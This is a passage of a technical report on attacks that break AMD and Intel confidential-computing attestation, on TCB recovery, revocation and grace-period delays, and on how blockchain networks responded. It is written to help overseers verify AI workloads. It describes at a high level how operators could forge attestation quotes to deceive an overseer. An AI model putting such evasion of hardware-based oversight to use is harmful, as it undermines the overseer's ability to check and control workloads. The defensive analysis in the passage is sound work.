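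Several of these attacks target the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. *RMPocalypse* (2025) found that attackers could tamper with the table while the chip was setting it up. The attack worked on every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates AMD's bulletin to 13 October 2025 and lists available firmware updates by generation.

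Fabricked followed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack could read protected memory and forge attestation reports, succeeded every time, and needed no physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw, which affects some Zen 5 products, to firmware that failed to check whether a memory-routing setting was locked. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another flaw in how the security processor exchanges data with main memory. A malicious hypervisor could make the processor use out-of-date data. The researchers gained read and write access to the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation, on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, and could also forge the contents of the attestation report. They told AMD in September 2025 and presented the work in August 2026. AMD accepted the flaw as in scope and issued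 an advisory.

AMD's bulletins make both flaws sound milder than the researchers' results do. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that Staleus could "potentially undermine" the integrity of a virtual machine. AMD scored Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, or medium severity. These scores measure the harm to a typical computer owner, who may not depend on attestation. An overseer should therefore decide when to start its emergency plan based on what an attack lets the attacker do. A plan that starts only when a vendor announces a "high" or "critical" flaw would have missed an attack that forges quotes every time.

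The Mior attack became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only, though the attacker also needs a device such as a graphics card in the server. The attack exploits a weakness in start-up, when the security processor's writes may never reach main memory, leaving part of the Reverse Map Table blank. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. Ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, made no difference.

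The team tested one Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. AMD dates its security-processor firmware for Mior to 12 August. It planned to give server makers the wider platform update in December, a month after the details became public.

Skyfall, published in the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data but has not produced forged quotes. It builds on a group of AMD flaws from July 2025 and depends on data that the processor leaves in its cache. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software could recover decrypted microcode updates and parts of a protected virtual machine's state. The Hacker News adds that the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but only after changing the virtual machine's kernel to pause at the right moment. The researchers say a real attacker would not need that change. AMD's microcode fix is also dated 12 August, with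 platform firmware due in November and fixes for embedded chips later.

Two other attacks on AMD also targeted the main processor. In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw, reported by Google researchers, that let an attacker load malicious microcode, and issued updates. A virtual machine can confirm that the fix is in place from its own attestation report. In January 2026, the German research centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, which affects Zen 1 to Zen 5. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* says the attack lets a malicious host run its own code inside someone else's protected virtual machine. This is a pure case of altered execution. AMD has issued microcode updates.

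Researchers published at least nine named attacks on SEV-SNP, including the interposer attacks, between the end of September 2025 and mid-November 2026, or about one every six weeks. Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and BreakFAST all exploit the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD chip, each through a different flaw. The Hacker News reports that the fix for Fabricked does not protect against Mior. Designers should expect more flaws of this kind, even after the latest patch.

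This record doesn't show that Intel's products are safer. Much of the recent AMD work comes from one group at ETH Zurich that specialises in this part of the chip. Schlüter and Shinde note that Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no comparable security processor. But TDX shares its attestation infrastructure with SGX, and TEE.fail and DDRop both forged TDX attestations.

### A genuine quote from another machine

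Attestation can also fail when every chip works as designed. A user normally connects to an enclave through attested TLS, which adds a quote to the web's standard encryption protocol. The quote is supposed to show that the other end of the connection is a genuine enclave running the right software.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the user knowing. The user checks a valid attestation quote from the legitimate server but encrypts the data for the compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented this.

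The flaw is rated high severity and affects products in use, including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the WhatsApp service that Trail of Bits audited. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is adding formal verification (mathematical proofs that a protocol has the intended properties) to its work on attested connections. That may improve later protocols, but a chip vendor can't fix this flaw with microcode because nothing is wrong with the chip.

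In private inference, a diverted connection could send users' prompts to an unprotected machine. An overseer collecting workload records might receive a log from one computer and a quote from another. According to SC Media, the flaw arises because the protocol focuses on whether the software is intact rather than on where the server is. Evidence about which machine is answering and who holds it, such as a custody endorsement, could help. It would have to be tied to the connection, or someone could take it from another machine along with the quote.

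### Which breaks an update can repair, and how far they spread

After a break, an overseer needs to know whether an update can repair the flaw. If it can, the overseer can set a deadline and refuse quotes from machines that miss it. If it can't, the existing machines stay vulnerable until someone replaces them or keeps attackers away from the hardware.

The overseer also needs to know whether one broken machine endangers trust in the rest. The worst case is a copied attestation key, although a verifier can limit the damage if it has a list of the Intel certificates to expect. When an attacker makes a chip sign a false statement, the key stays inside the chip and the statement carries that chip's identity, so the table lists these cases as "that chip only". "No" means that the published attack exposed or altered particular enclaves or virtual machines without forging quotes.

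Limiting an attack to "that chip only" gives less protection when one operator owns the whole site. The operator could repeat a software attack on every machine, and DDRop takes only minutes to install. None of the attacks in the table requires opening a chip.

| Break | Public | Affected technology | Access and equipment | Can an update repair it? | Does one broken machine endanger the others? |
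|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Intel SGX | Software | Yes | Yes: copied key and anonymous quotes |
| SGAxe | June 2020 | Intel SGX | Software | Yes | Yes: copied key |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Intel SGX | Software | Yes | Yes: copied key |
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, about $10 | Yes | That chip only |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Yes | That chip only |
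| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Yes | That chip only |
| Staleus | August 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Yes | That chip only |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software, plus a device such as a graphics card | Yes; platform firmware due December 2026 | That chip only |
| Plundervolt | December 2019 | Intel SGX | Software | Yes | No |
| CrossTalk | June 2020 | Intel SGX | Software | Yes | No |
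| Malicious microcode | February 2025 | AMD SEV | Software | Yes | No |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Yes | No |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Yes; fixes for embedded chips due later | No |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical access, under $1,000 | No | Yes: copied key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA GPUs through the CPU | Physical access, under $1,000 | No | Yes on Intel: copied key. No on AMD |
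| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, about $50 | No | Yes on Intel, where an enclave holds the key. That chip only on AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, $159 in parts | No | That chip only, for the forged TDX reports |
| Relayed connections | July 2026 | Attested TLS | A compromised machine to receive the connection | Not by a chip update; the protocol has to change | Yes: connections meant for sound machines can end at the compromised one |

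## Withdrawing and restoring trust in broken hardware

When an update can repair a break, the vendor has to fix the machines and give verifiers a way to tell fixed machines from unfixed ones. Intel calls this process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, and it applies to a whole class of processors at once. If someone has stolen one machine's key, the vendor can revoke that machine's certificate instead. In both cases, a verifier's decisions stay the same until it gets the vendor's latest data, and Intel's default settings can delay some of that data by a year.

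### TCB recovery step by step

Each updatable part of an Intel processor's TCB has a security version number, which Intel can raise when it fixes a flaw. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice on Intel's customer forum, explains that the processor checks this number when it loads microcode and rejects a lower one. This stops an operator from going back to a vulnerable version. A typical recovery then runs as follows:

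1. Intel releases new microcode with a higher security version number.
2. Computer makers build the microcode into the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and test it on each of their products.
3. The operator installs the new BIOS and restarts the machine. The processor derives new keys from the higher version number.
4. Intel publishes certificates for the new keys, along with a signed list of the versions it considers secure.
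5. After a grace period, verifiers receive the new list by default, and unpatched machines come back as "out of date".

The new keys matter as much as the repair because, without them, someone who had copied a key before the update could keep using it and claim to have a patched machine. According to van Schaik and colleagues, an older SGX machine can derive keys only for its current security version and lower ones, so a thief who takes keys from an unpatched machine cannot produce the patched version's keys.

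AMD gets the same property from a chain of hashes. The chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly, and each further hash gives the seed for the next lower firmware version:

seed for version v − 1 = hash(seed for version v)

Because the hash can't be reversed, someone who steals the seed for version 5 can compute the seeds for version 4 and below, but not the one for version 6. A verifier can therefore shut out the thief by requiring version 6. Before SEV-SNP, AMD's signing key stayed the same across firmware updates, so a key stolen through old firmware could sign reports for any version.

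The chain protects nothing if the root seed leaks. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. No firmware requirement can restore trust in reports from Milan chips, so an overseer should probably stop relying on them.

### Where the delays arise

The first delay comes before the public knows about the flaw, while the vendor prepares a fix. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website for van Schaik and colleagues' survey, gives the dates for ÆPIC Leak. Researchers told Intel about the flaw in December 2021, and it became public in August 2022. Intel first planned to make attestation reflect the fix in March 2023, seven months after disclosure. It then moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Until then,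 an unpatched machine could still get the best attestation result, even though code for the attack was public.

Computer makers add the next delay. A faulty BIOS update can damage the motherboard, so each maker has to check the update on each product. Operators then have to install it, often by hand.

An operating system can deliver microcode much faster, because the processor has to reload it at every start. Van Schaik and colleagues found that Microsoft released Windows updates for three of six SGX vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure, though the slowest two took 83 days. On older SGX machines, however, these updates could not restore trusted status. The processor had already derived its attestation keys by the time Windows or Linux started, so the machine had the new protection but still attested with the old version number. Intel explained this to a customer whose machine was still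 out of date after the latest Linux microcode update, and said the fix had to come through the BIOS. SGX treats the operating system as potentially hostile, so Intel had some reason not to depend on it for updates.

### The SGX.Fail survey

To measure the computer makers' part of the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. They found about 173,000 microcode updates in the files. About 5,300 of these were a product's first fix for one of six well-known SGX vulnerabilities.

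The researchers then counted the days between public disclosure of each vulnerability and the arrival of the fix. Manufacturers' median delays ranged from 25 days for HP to 125 days for Lenovo, and the median across manufacturers was 52 days. Delays varied widely between products, and some products had the fix before the vulnerability became public. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of ordinary software in which 78.8% of vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

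The records were incomplete because manufacturers sometimes removed old updates without saying what they had contained. The researchers also had to trust the upload dates. Each company packed its files differently, so the search may have missed some microcode. The researchers could not tell how many products never received a fix, and they calculated their percentages as if every product that could get one had done so by the end of the survey.

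The survey also measured when a fix became available, which may be long before anyone installed it. For both reasons, 52 days probably underestimates how long a typical machine stayed vulnerable. An AI data centre might do better, since its operator buys large numbers of a few server models and employs people to maintain them.

AMD machines may get microcode updates later than Intel machines. Across all microcode updates, including those unrelated to security, the median time to reach a BIOS update was 61 days for Intel and 98 days for AMD. The researchers did not know the reason for the difference.

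### Updates without a restart

Intel later added a way to raise the security version while the machine is running. The operating system loads the new microcode, the operator shuts down every enclave, and the processor updates its security version before the enclaves start again. Intel says some microcode still takes full effect only when the BIOS loads it. The mechanism came too late for machines that use the older group-signature attestation.

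Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* shows how much the patching work can differ between recovery rounds. For the February 2026 round, operators needed only a new version of the TDX software module, which some systems can load without a restart. The August 2025 round required new BIOS versions for Xeon 6 servers. An overseer therefore cannot set one realistic patching deadline for every flaw.

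Mistakes in the fix or in the attestation service can also disrupt the schedule. In 2022, Intel postponed enforcement planned for July because an update caused faults on some products, and set a new target of no later than April 2023. According to Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, in May 2025 Intel's service required a BIOS update from some machines when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. An overseer who treated every "out of date" result as evidence of cheating would have accused honest operators.

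### A grace period of up to a year

If Intel marked every unpatched machine as out of date on the day it disclosed a flaw, many services would stop working for users who had not yet been able to update. Intel therefore gave operators a fixed grace period under the older system, in which every verifier had to send its quotes to Intel. The period was the same for all software companies, although some wanted a longer one and some wanted none.

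Verifiers that check quotes themselves can now choose whether to receive Intel's new verification data on the day of disclosure (the "early" version) or 12 months later (the "standard" version, which is the default).

| Recovery round | "Early" data | "Standard" data, the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

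In early December 2026, a verifier on the default setting is therefore still using the data from August 2025. It can give the best result to a TDX machine that lacks the February 2026 fixes.

Beekman (2025) says in *Act now* that the old and new data were once valid side by side for at most six weeks. The overlap grew to six months for the March 2024 round and 12 months for the November 2024 round. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation products and so gains from the warning, but Intel's schedule confirms the 12-month overlap.

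Beekman's main complaint was that verifiers could not tell the versions apart. Both had valid Intel signatures, so a cloud company could supply the older data and put off a security update for a year without its customer noticing. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of the numbers that identify each version. This solves the problem only if the verifier checks that its data has a recent enough number.

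An overseer's verifier should request the newest version of its data directly from Intel rather than from the operator. The overseer can still give operators time to patch, but it then sets the deadline itself and knows which machines have missed it.

### Revoking a single machine

TCB recovery can repair a flaw across a product line, but it is poorly suited to dealing with one stolen key. For such cases, Intel maintains a revocation list of provisioning certificates. Each certificate belongs to one processor or platform, so Intel can revoke the stolen key's certificate without affecting other machines. A verifier with the updated list then rejects any quote that depends on that certificate, even if the signature is valid and the machine appears fully patched.

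This was much harder with Enhanced Privacy ID, the anonymous group signature scheme that SGX used at first. In its most private mode, even Intel could not link two signatures to the same chip, so a verifier that found a forged quote had no machine identity to block.

Attestation reports included a group number that corresponded to a processor type and microcode version. This made it possible to block a whole group, but doing so also shut out every uncompromised machine in it. Intel did not publish what each number meant, so van Schaik and colleagues needed its help to identify the vulnerable groups for the Secret Network. Updated machines could move to a new group. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes this process for its management engine, a separate component that uses the same signature scheme. A higher security version puts the machine in a new group, and software on the machine obtains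 the new keys automatically.

### The TEE.fail revocation

The TEE.fail attack, disclosed on 28 October 2025, was a public test of Intel's revocation system. The researchers also released a bot that gave anyone who asked fake attestations signed with a genuine key.

In a notice to customers, Intel said it had updated its revocation lists to limit the effect of the bot's quotes. It asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their copy of the list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after disclosure. A verifier with the new list should reject the forged quotes.

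Verifiers with an older copy of the revocation list would still accept the bot's fake quotes. Intel warned that the sample verification tool the researchers supplied with the bot used a stored list and would keep accepting them. Other verifiers also store Intel's data to avoid downloading it for every check. Intel says verification data commonly expires after 30 days. A verifier that downloaded the revocation list just before the change and kept it for 30 days would have accepted the bot's quotes until 9 December, six weeks after disclosure.

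These were unusually good conditions for revocation. The researchers had announced the theft, and anyone could get a sample quote from the bot, which contained the certificate Intel needed to revoke. A thief who wanted to deceive an overseer would keep the key secret and use it sparingly.

### What revocation cannot do

Revoking a stolen attestation key depends on someone discovering the theft. Intel asks customers to report suspected misuse, but a verifier may not notice any, because a forged quote can pass every check. An empty revocation list shows only that Intel has not revoked any keys, and some may still have been stolen.

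The theft may also have happened long before the machine went into service. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's customer forum, Elod raises the case of a second-hand processor whose earlier owner extracted the key and saved it for later. Locking the server in a cage would then protect the chip but not the key. Elod asked whether Intel had an official way to issue new keys, how long it would take, and whether an operator could combine it with a physical inspection and a seal. An overseer would need these answers before accepting used hardware, but nobody had replied by November 2025.

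Revocation also does not repair a physical weakness. Intel revoked the key behind the TEE.fail bot, but the same attack still works on other machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes. An operator whose certificate is revoked could then extract the key from another server.

Revoking a certificate cannot recover data that has already leaked. It also casts doubt on old records, because whoever stole the key may have been forging quotes for months before the revocation took effect. An overseer who has kept past quotes can at least find the ones that relied on the revoked certificate and look for other evidence about those periods.

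### New keys through a factory reset

If a machine is still reported as out of date after a TCB recovery, Intel's *Encountered Error* recommends using the newest BIOS together with SGX factory reset, a BIOS setting on some servers.

A reset could also help after a theft because, as the Ritual essay explains, it gives the server a new platform identity. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement design ties a custody endorsement to the platform identity. After the reset, the old endorsement no longer matches, so a verifier that requires a current one would reject quotes forged under the old identity. The operator would then sign an endorsement for the new identity.

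According to the 2026 essay, the endorsement is optional and Intel had not yet released the tools for it. Even after a reset, a verifier that checks only Intel's certificates could keep accepting the old key until Intel revoked the certificate, so an overseer should ask for both the reset and the revocation. The reset also needs to happen after the machine is physically protected, since someone with access could otherwise steal the new key too.

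### Hardware past its support period

Vendors eventually stop fixing old processors. Intel does this in two stages. When baseline servicing ends, a product no longer gets general updates, although Intel may offer further updates for a fee. When the product's servicing lifetime ends, Intel stops checking it for vulnerabilities, and attestation is supposed to stop giving any positive result.

That last change comes at the first recovery round after support ends, when Intel adds the warning to its verification data. Only verifiers using the newest data are sure to receive it then. If support ended the day after the August 2025 round, a verifier using "early" data would receive the warning in February 2026. A verifier on the default schedule might not receive it until February 2027, so the processor could keep getting good results for 18 months after Intel stopped looking for flaws in it.

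On 31 March 2026, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a key from Intel's Gemini Lake platform, a family of low-power Pentium and Celeron chips. Intel (2026) responded on 8 April that the key decrypts each device's SGX key, and that only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, were affected, not TDX. Some of the affected hardware was past its support period. Intel also said that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked recent fixes and that the manufacturer had not configured properly.

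Mark Ermolov, of the same company, had earlier claimed to have read the root provisioning key from an Intel processor, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

Intel responded to the 2026 disclosure with advice and warnings. It told computer makers to lock the firmware settings properly and customers to install all existing fixes. It also planned to update its certification service to point to a security advisory for the affected chips. One of the two affected processor versions had already left baseline servicing, so its owners could not count on a new fix.

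Few AI developers would use Celeron processors in a data centre, but the case still matters if a verifier accepts quotes from any genuine SGX chip. Someone could then use a key from a cheap, obsolete computer to try to pass that computer off as part of the fleet. A verifier can prevent this by accepting quotes only from processor models the operator has declared.

### Choices for the designer

The usual 30-day expiry for revocation lists is too long for an overseer, given what happened with the TEE.fail bot. Downloading the list every day takes little effort. If a download fails, the verifier could keep using the last copy for a fixed period, perhaps two or three days, and then stop giving full trust to new quotes. The operator should not control the connection the verifier uses to download the list, because the operator could then block updates to keep a stolen key working.

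Designers should also keep the revocation list separate from patch-level data. One way Intel gives operators more time is by holding back new patch-level data until the old data expires. Intel's instructions for this do not include the revocation list, but a designer who freezes the whole data store would delay revocations too. Intel's verification software can also accept expired data if the verifier ignores the warning. That might be reasonable for patch levels during a difficult update, but a verifier that accepts an expired revocation list would miss any newer revocations.

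**How long should the grace period be?** Intel's *Platform TCB* advises verifiers to accept out-of-date machines only "within well-defined limits". Its sample policies can set a minimum date for the machine's patch level, refuse machines with particular known flaws, or accept an out-of-date machine for up to seven months from the date of its patch level. In the seven-month example, a code comment says a machine must pass both tests, but the code accepts a machine that passes either one. The example also counts machines that still need a configuration change as up to date.

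Seven months is hard to justify for a flaw that lets the operator forge quotes. The SGX.Fail survey suggests that computer makers often need one to four months to supply a BIOS update, so refusing every unpatched machine immediately would cut off many honest operators. A sensible compromise is to stop relying on quotes alone as soon as such a flaw becomes public, but let the machines keep running under other checks until a fix is available. The overseer can then set a short deadline for installing it, such as two weeks. The deadline can be longer for flaws that do not threaten attestation or the secrets in the enclave.

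The verifier's information about flaws is incomplete. Until a release in late 2025, Intel's verification library could omit some advisories about the TDX module, although the overall status it returned was correct. A policy that blocked machines only by advisory number could therefore have missed a vulnerable one. Some fixes have to be made in the enclave's own software, and Intel says its verification data cannot show whether the developer has included them. The overseer has to check this using the measurement and a code review.

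Revoking a single certificate makes sense when one key has leaked and nothing suggests that the operator could easily take another. If the operator can repeat the attack in software on every server it owns, the overseer should withdraw trust from all the affected machines until they have a fix. If no fix can restore trust, as with the root seed in EPYC Milan, the withdrawal should be permanent.

Physical attacks do not fit this rule well. DDRop works against SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, so refusing every vulnerable class would rule out most of the servers that can attest. An overseer who still wants to use these servers has to decide whether to trust each one based on evidence of who has had access to it since it left the factory.

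## What happened to systems that relied on enclaves

Few deployments have gone through an enclave break in public, and most of those are blockchains. Their histories are still useful to a designer because they show what people did when attestation became unreliable and how much they had prepared. For each one, a designer can ask what depended on the enclave, what failed, what kept working, how long the response took, and what changed afterwards.

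### Secret Network in 2022

On most blockchains, anyone can read every payment and the data inside every smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Secret Network was built to keep this information private. Users encrypt their messages, and SGX enclaves on the network's nodes (its computers) decrypt them and run the contracts. The network introduced smart contracts in September 2020, and by October 2022 its tokens were worth about $150 million in total.

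All of this privacy depended on one 32-byte secret, the consensus seed. Every enclave held a copy, and the keys for messages and account balances all came from it. According to Van Schaik and colleagues, a new node obtained the seed by publishing its attestation. The existing nodes checked that it ran the right software on hardware Intel considered secure, then encrypted the seed so that only the new enclave could read it. A node that wanted to propose blocks also had to deposit at least $35,000 or so, but Secret's developers deliberately let ordinary nodes join with attestation alone, because services such as block explorers need to query the encrypted data.

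When ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022, Secret's community believed it did not affect the network. The documentation said nodes needed a feature of Intel's server platforms, and the published attack had not covered any processor with that feature. However, the network also accepted other machines, including a family of small servers that had the flaw. The researchers bought one of these servers, joined as an ordinary operator and extracted the seed. They used it to decrypt their own transaction on the live network and a private image they had created for the test. The seed would also have revealed every other user's balances and transfer history.

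Secret Network (2022) says the researchers reported the problem on 3 October. The developers froze registration the next day by cancelling the access key that new nodes needed for Intel's attestation service. On 2 November, they reopened registration to processor types without the flaw and ejected the vulnerable nodes. After the researchers' disclosure, Intel brought its recovery date forward to 29 November for some platforms. From that date, the network could readmit patched machines.

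The developers took one day to respond to the researchers' message, but by then the flaw had been public for eight weeks. SGX.Fail calls those eight weeks the most critical period. Joining the network with a vulnerable PC took no expertise, and anyone who joined kept an encrypted copy of the seed on their own disk. They could work on extracting the seed later without contacting the network again.

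**Did anyone else take the seed?** Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. Secret Network told users that about 20 such machines, including the researchers' own, had joined after the flaw became public. It linked nearly all the others to known participants and said it was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

The researchers were less sure, and their view is better supported. Secret's estimate relies on registration records, and SGX.Fail explains that someone already running a non-vulnerable node could have given the seed to a vulnerable machine without creating a record. Secret Network accepted that this attack was possible in theory but considered it implausible. The 4% figure is a reasonable count of careless operators, but it leaves out anyone who deliberately avoided registering a vulnerable machine.

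Past transactions remain exposed because their encrypted contents are on a public ledger that anyone can copy, and the seed had not changed since launch. The network later moved to a new seed, and node operators deleted the old one. This protects later transactions, but nobody can re-encrypt copies others already have. Van Schaik and colleagues advise users to assume that every transaction made under the old seed is no longer private.

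The funds were safe because the nodes agreed on the ledger without using enclaves. Operators with large deposits proposed blocks under an ordinary consensus protocol, so someone with the seed could read balances but not change them or create tokens. Digital assets whose hidden data included a login key were the exception, since a thief could read the key and use it. Secret's documentation had correctly warned that an SGX break would compromise users' privacy but not the integrity of the ledger, and SGX.Fail gives the network credit for this. However, the developers needed outsiders to tell them that the break applied to their network.

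Phala, another company that ran a private blockchain on SGX, observed that the secrecy of the whole network had depended on its least secure node. A third network, Oasis, said that it gave encryption keys only to committees of trusted operators and required nodes to renew their attestations regularly, and that these measures kept the risk of exposure low throughout. Secret's nodes, by contrast, stored the seed so that they would not have to attest again after a restart. Oasis's restricted committees probably mattered more than its regular attestation, because Intel's service was still passing unpatched machines.

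After the break, Secret limited new nodes to server-class hardware, promised closer contact with Intel and began building a way to change the seed routinely. SGX.Fail also suggested freezing registration automatically whenever a new SGX flaw becomes public.

### PowerDVD and the out-of-date PCs

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used SGX to hide the disc keys from the PC's owner, who might want to copy films. The player came without keys and downloaded them from CyberLink's server after passing attestation.

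CyberLink's server also accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues took a PC that lacked the fix for Foreshadow and extracted its attestation keys. They could then sign their own quotes, so CyberLink's server sent the disc keys to a program running outside any enclave. The researchers used those disc keys to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free media player, on a Linux computer without SGX.

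Very little protection remained in this case. The copy-protection system lets publishers revoke a leaked key so that it won't open future discs, but this doesn't protect discs people already own. The researchers recommended giving each small group of customers its own key. CyberLink could then use a pirated film to identify which group's key had leaked, and revoke that key without affecting everyone else.

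This report gives no response time for PowerDVD because CyberLink had accepted the risk in advance. SGX.Fail expected the company to keep trusting unpatched machines because asking people to update their BIOS before watching a film was impractical. Intel had also dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors, so CyberLink's customers depended on ageing PCs.

### Security or availability

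Van Schaik and colleagues see the same dilemma in both cases. A company that accepts only fully patched machines loses customers who cannot get an update or do not know how to install one, but if it accepts unpatched machines, it sends its secrets to hardware with published flaws. With several SGX breaks in a year and months of waiting for each patch, a company could face this choice almost continuously. The researchers argue that market forces push companies to keep their customers.

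PowerDVD fits this description well, because CyberLink received the warning and chose to ignore it. Secret Network's nodes did check the attestation result, but Intel's service reported the vulnerable machines as trusted, so a stricter policy based on the same result would have made no difference. Secret needed to act on the public news of the flaw before the attestation data reflected it.

The registration freeze also shows that a system can restrict service without shutting down. For about a month, nobody could add a node, but existing nodes could keep running and users did not have to do anything. This worked because giving the seed to a new machine is a separate step from processing transactions on an old one. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend that other enclave developers do something similar after a flaw becomes known, admitting new machines only by invitation or on the basis of existing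 trust. The freeze did not protect against vulnerable nodes that already held the seed, and Secret took another four weeks to eject them.

An AI evaluator could make the same separation. If a new flaw appeared, the evaluator could stop sending confidential test questions to more machines but let tests already under way continue, if it could accept the risk to the questions on the machines running them.

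### WireTap and TEE.fail

When WireTap became public on 30 September 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had needed less than 45 minutes to extract a server's attestation key. They used forged quotes to obtain the keys for contract data on Phala and Secret. They also targeted the storage network Crust and IntegriTEE, another blockchain project that used SGX.

In the attack on Secret's test network, a forged enclave joined and received the seed, much as in 2022. The rule limiting new nodes to server-class hardware did not prevent this, because WireTap worked on servers.

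Secret responded faster this time. The researchers had warned it privately, and Secret Network says that by the time the attack became public, it had stopped accepting new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted ones and changed the seed. Changing the seed had been very difficult under the original design, so the work that began after the 2022 break seems to have helped. Secret had no evidence that anyone else had used the attack.

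Phala (2025) announced on the day the attack was published that it was shutting down its SGX machines. It said the attack had not affected its network, because a restricted group of "gatekeepers" held the master key and no new gatekeepers had joined since deployment. It moved to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, and described TDX as hardened against attacks on the memory bus. Four weeks later, TEE.fail demonstrated an attack on TDX. Restricting who held the key was a sound defence, but Phala's choice of replacement hardware relied on nobody having yet demonstrated the attack on it.

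Oasis reported no disruption. Nodes needed approval through the network's governance process to join the committee that manages its keys, and a large deposit to run its private contracts. The keys for encrypting transactions changed regularly, and nodes erased the old ones. The key managers used an older version of SGX with a different form of memory encryption. Oasis claimed that the researchers "couldn't compromise" it, but it was not among the networks they attacked in public. Oasis added further governance requirements after a private warning, which contradicts Secret's statement that, as far as it knew, no other project had acted in advance.

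Flashbots, the research company behind the Ethereum block-building system BuilderNet, changed nothing in response to TEE.fail. The researchers had attacked a BuilderNet instance in their own laboratory. The live system accepted only approved operators using approved cloud providers, and it checked each machine's network address against a list. Flashbots noted that TEE.fail also mentioned forging Microsoft Azure's attestations, but said a forged attestation alone would not get past the address list.

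### Did every network restrict who could join?

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* claims that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them afterwards. If this is right, the people with the most experience of running enclaves among strangers have concluded that a valid attestation quote isn't enough. The public record supports the claim better for some networks than for others.

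| System | What the researchers attacked | Limits on joining before the attack, beyond attestation | Change reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Network | Test network | Server-class hardware, but no approval of operators | New nodes suspended, list of trusted nodes, new seed |
| Phala | SGX-based contracts; later its TDX software | Restricted group held the master key | SGX shut down |
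| Oasis | Not a published target | Governance approval or a large deposit | Further governance requirements |
| BuilderNet | Laboratory instance | Approved operators, clouds and network addresses | None |
| Crust | SGX-based storage | None mentioned in its clarification | None mentioned |
| IntegriTEE | SGX-based system | No details | "Migrated or added allowlists", according to the essay |
| Automata | Test network | None in the basic check; some customers add their own | "Migrated or added allowlists", according to the essay |

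The claim holds for Secret, Phala, Oasis and BuilderNet, according to their own statements. Crust is a possible exception. As summarised in DePIN Hub's *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025), Crust says that blockchain consensus and redundant copies protect its users' assets and files, and that the attack requires physical control of particular servers. Redundancy is a weaker defence if attackers can forge quotes. Phala's notice says an attacker could produce fake proofs of storage, and a network that uses such proofs to count copies could overcount them.

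The essay groups IntegriTEE and Automata with other projects and does not say what each one changed. Automata supplies software that checks Intel quotes on a blockchain, and isn't really a network that operators join. According to the essay, the software is deployed on 11 live networks. TEE.fail's forged quote passed this check. Some of Automata's customers also restrict software measurements or network addresses, but any customer that relied on the quote alone was vulnerable to the same forgery.

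The claim also covers only networks that published a response, and a network with no good answer had less reason to publish one. In the discussion below the essay, its writer notes that DFINITY, which develops the Internet Computer blockchain and had a test group of machines using AMD SEV-SNP, had not responded publicly to TEE.fail. The essay therefore shows a strong tendency among networks that responded publicly, but does not establish its broader conclusion that "everyone moved to permissioned" or was already there.

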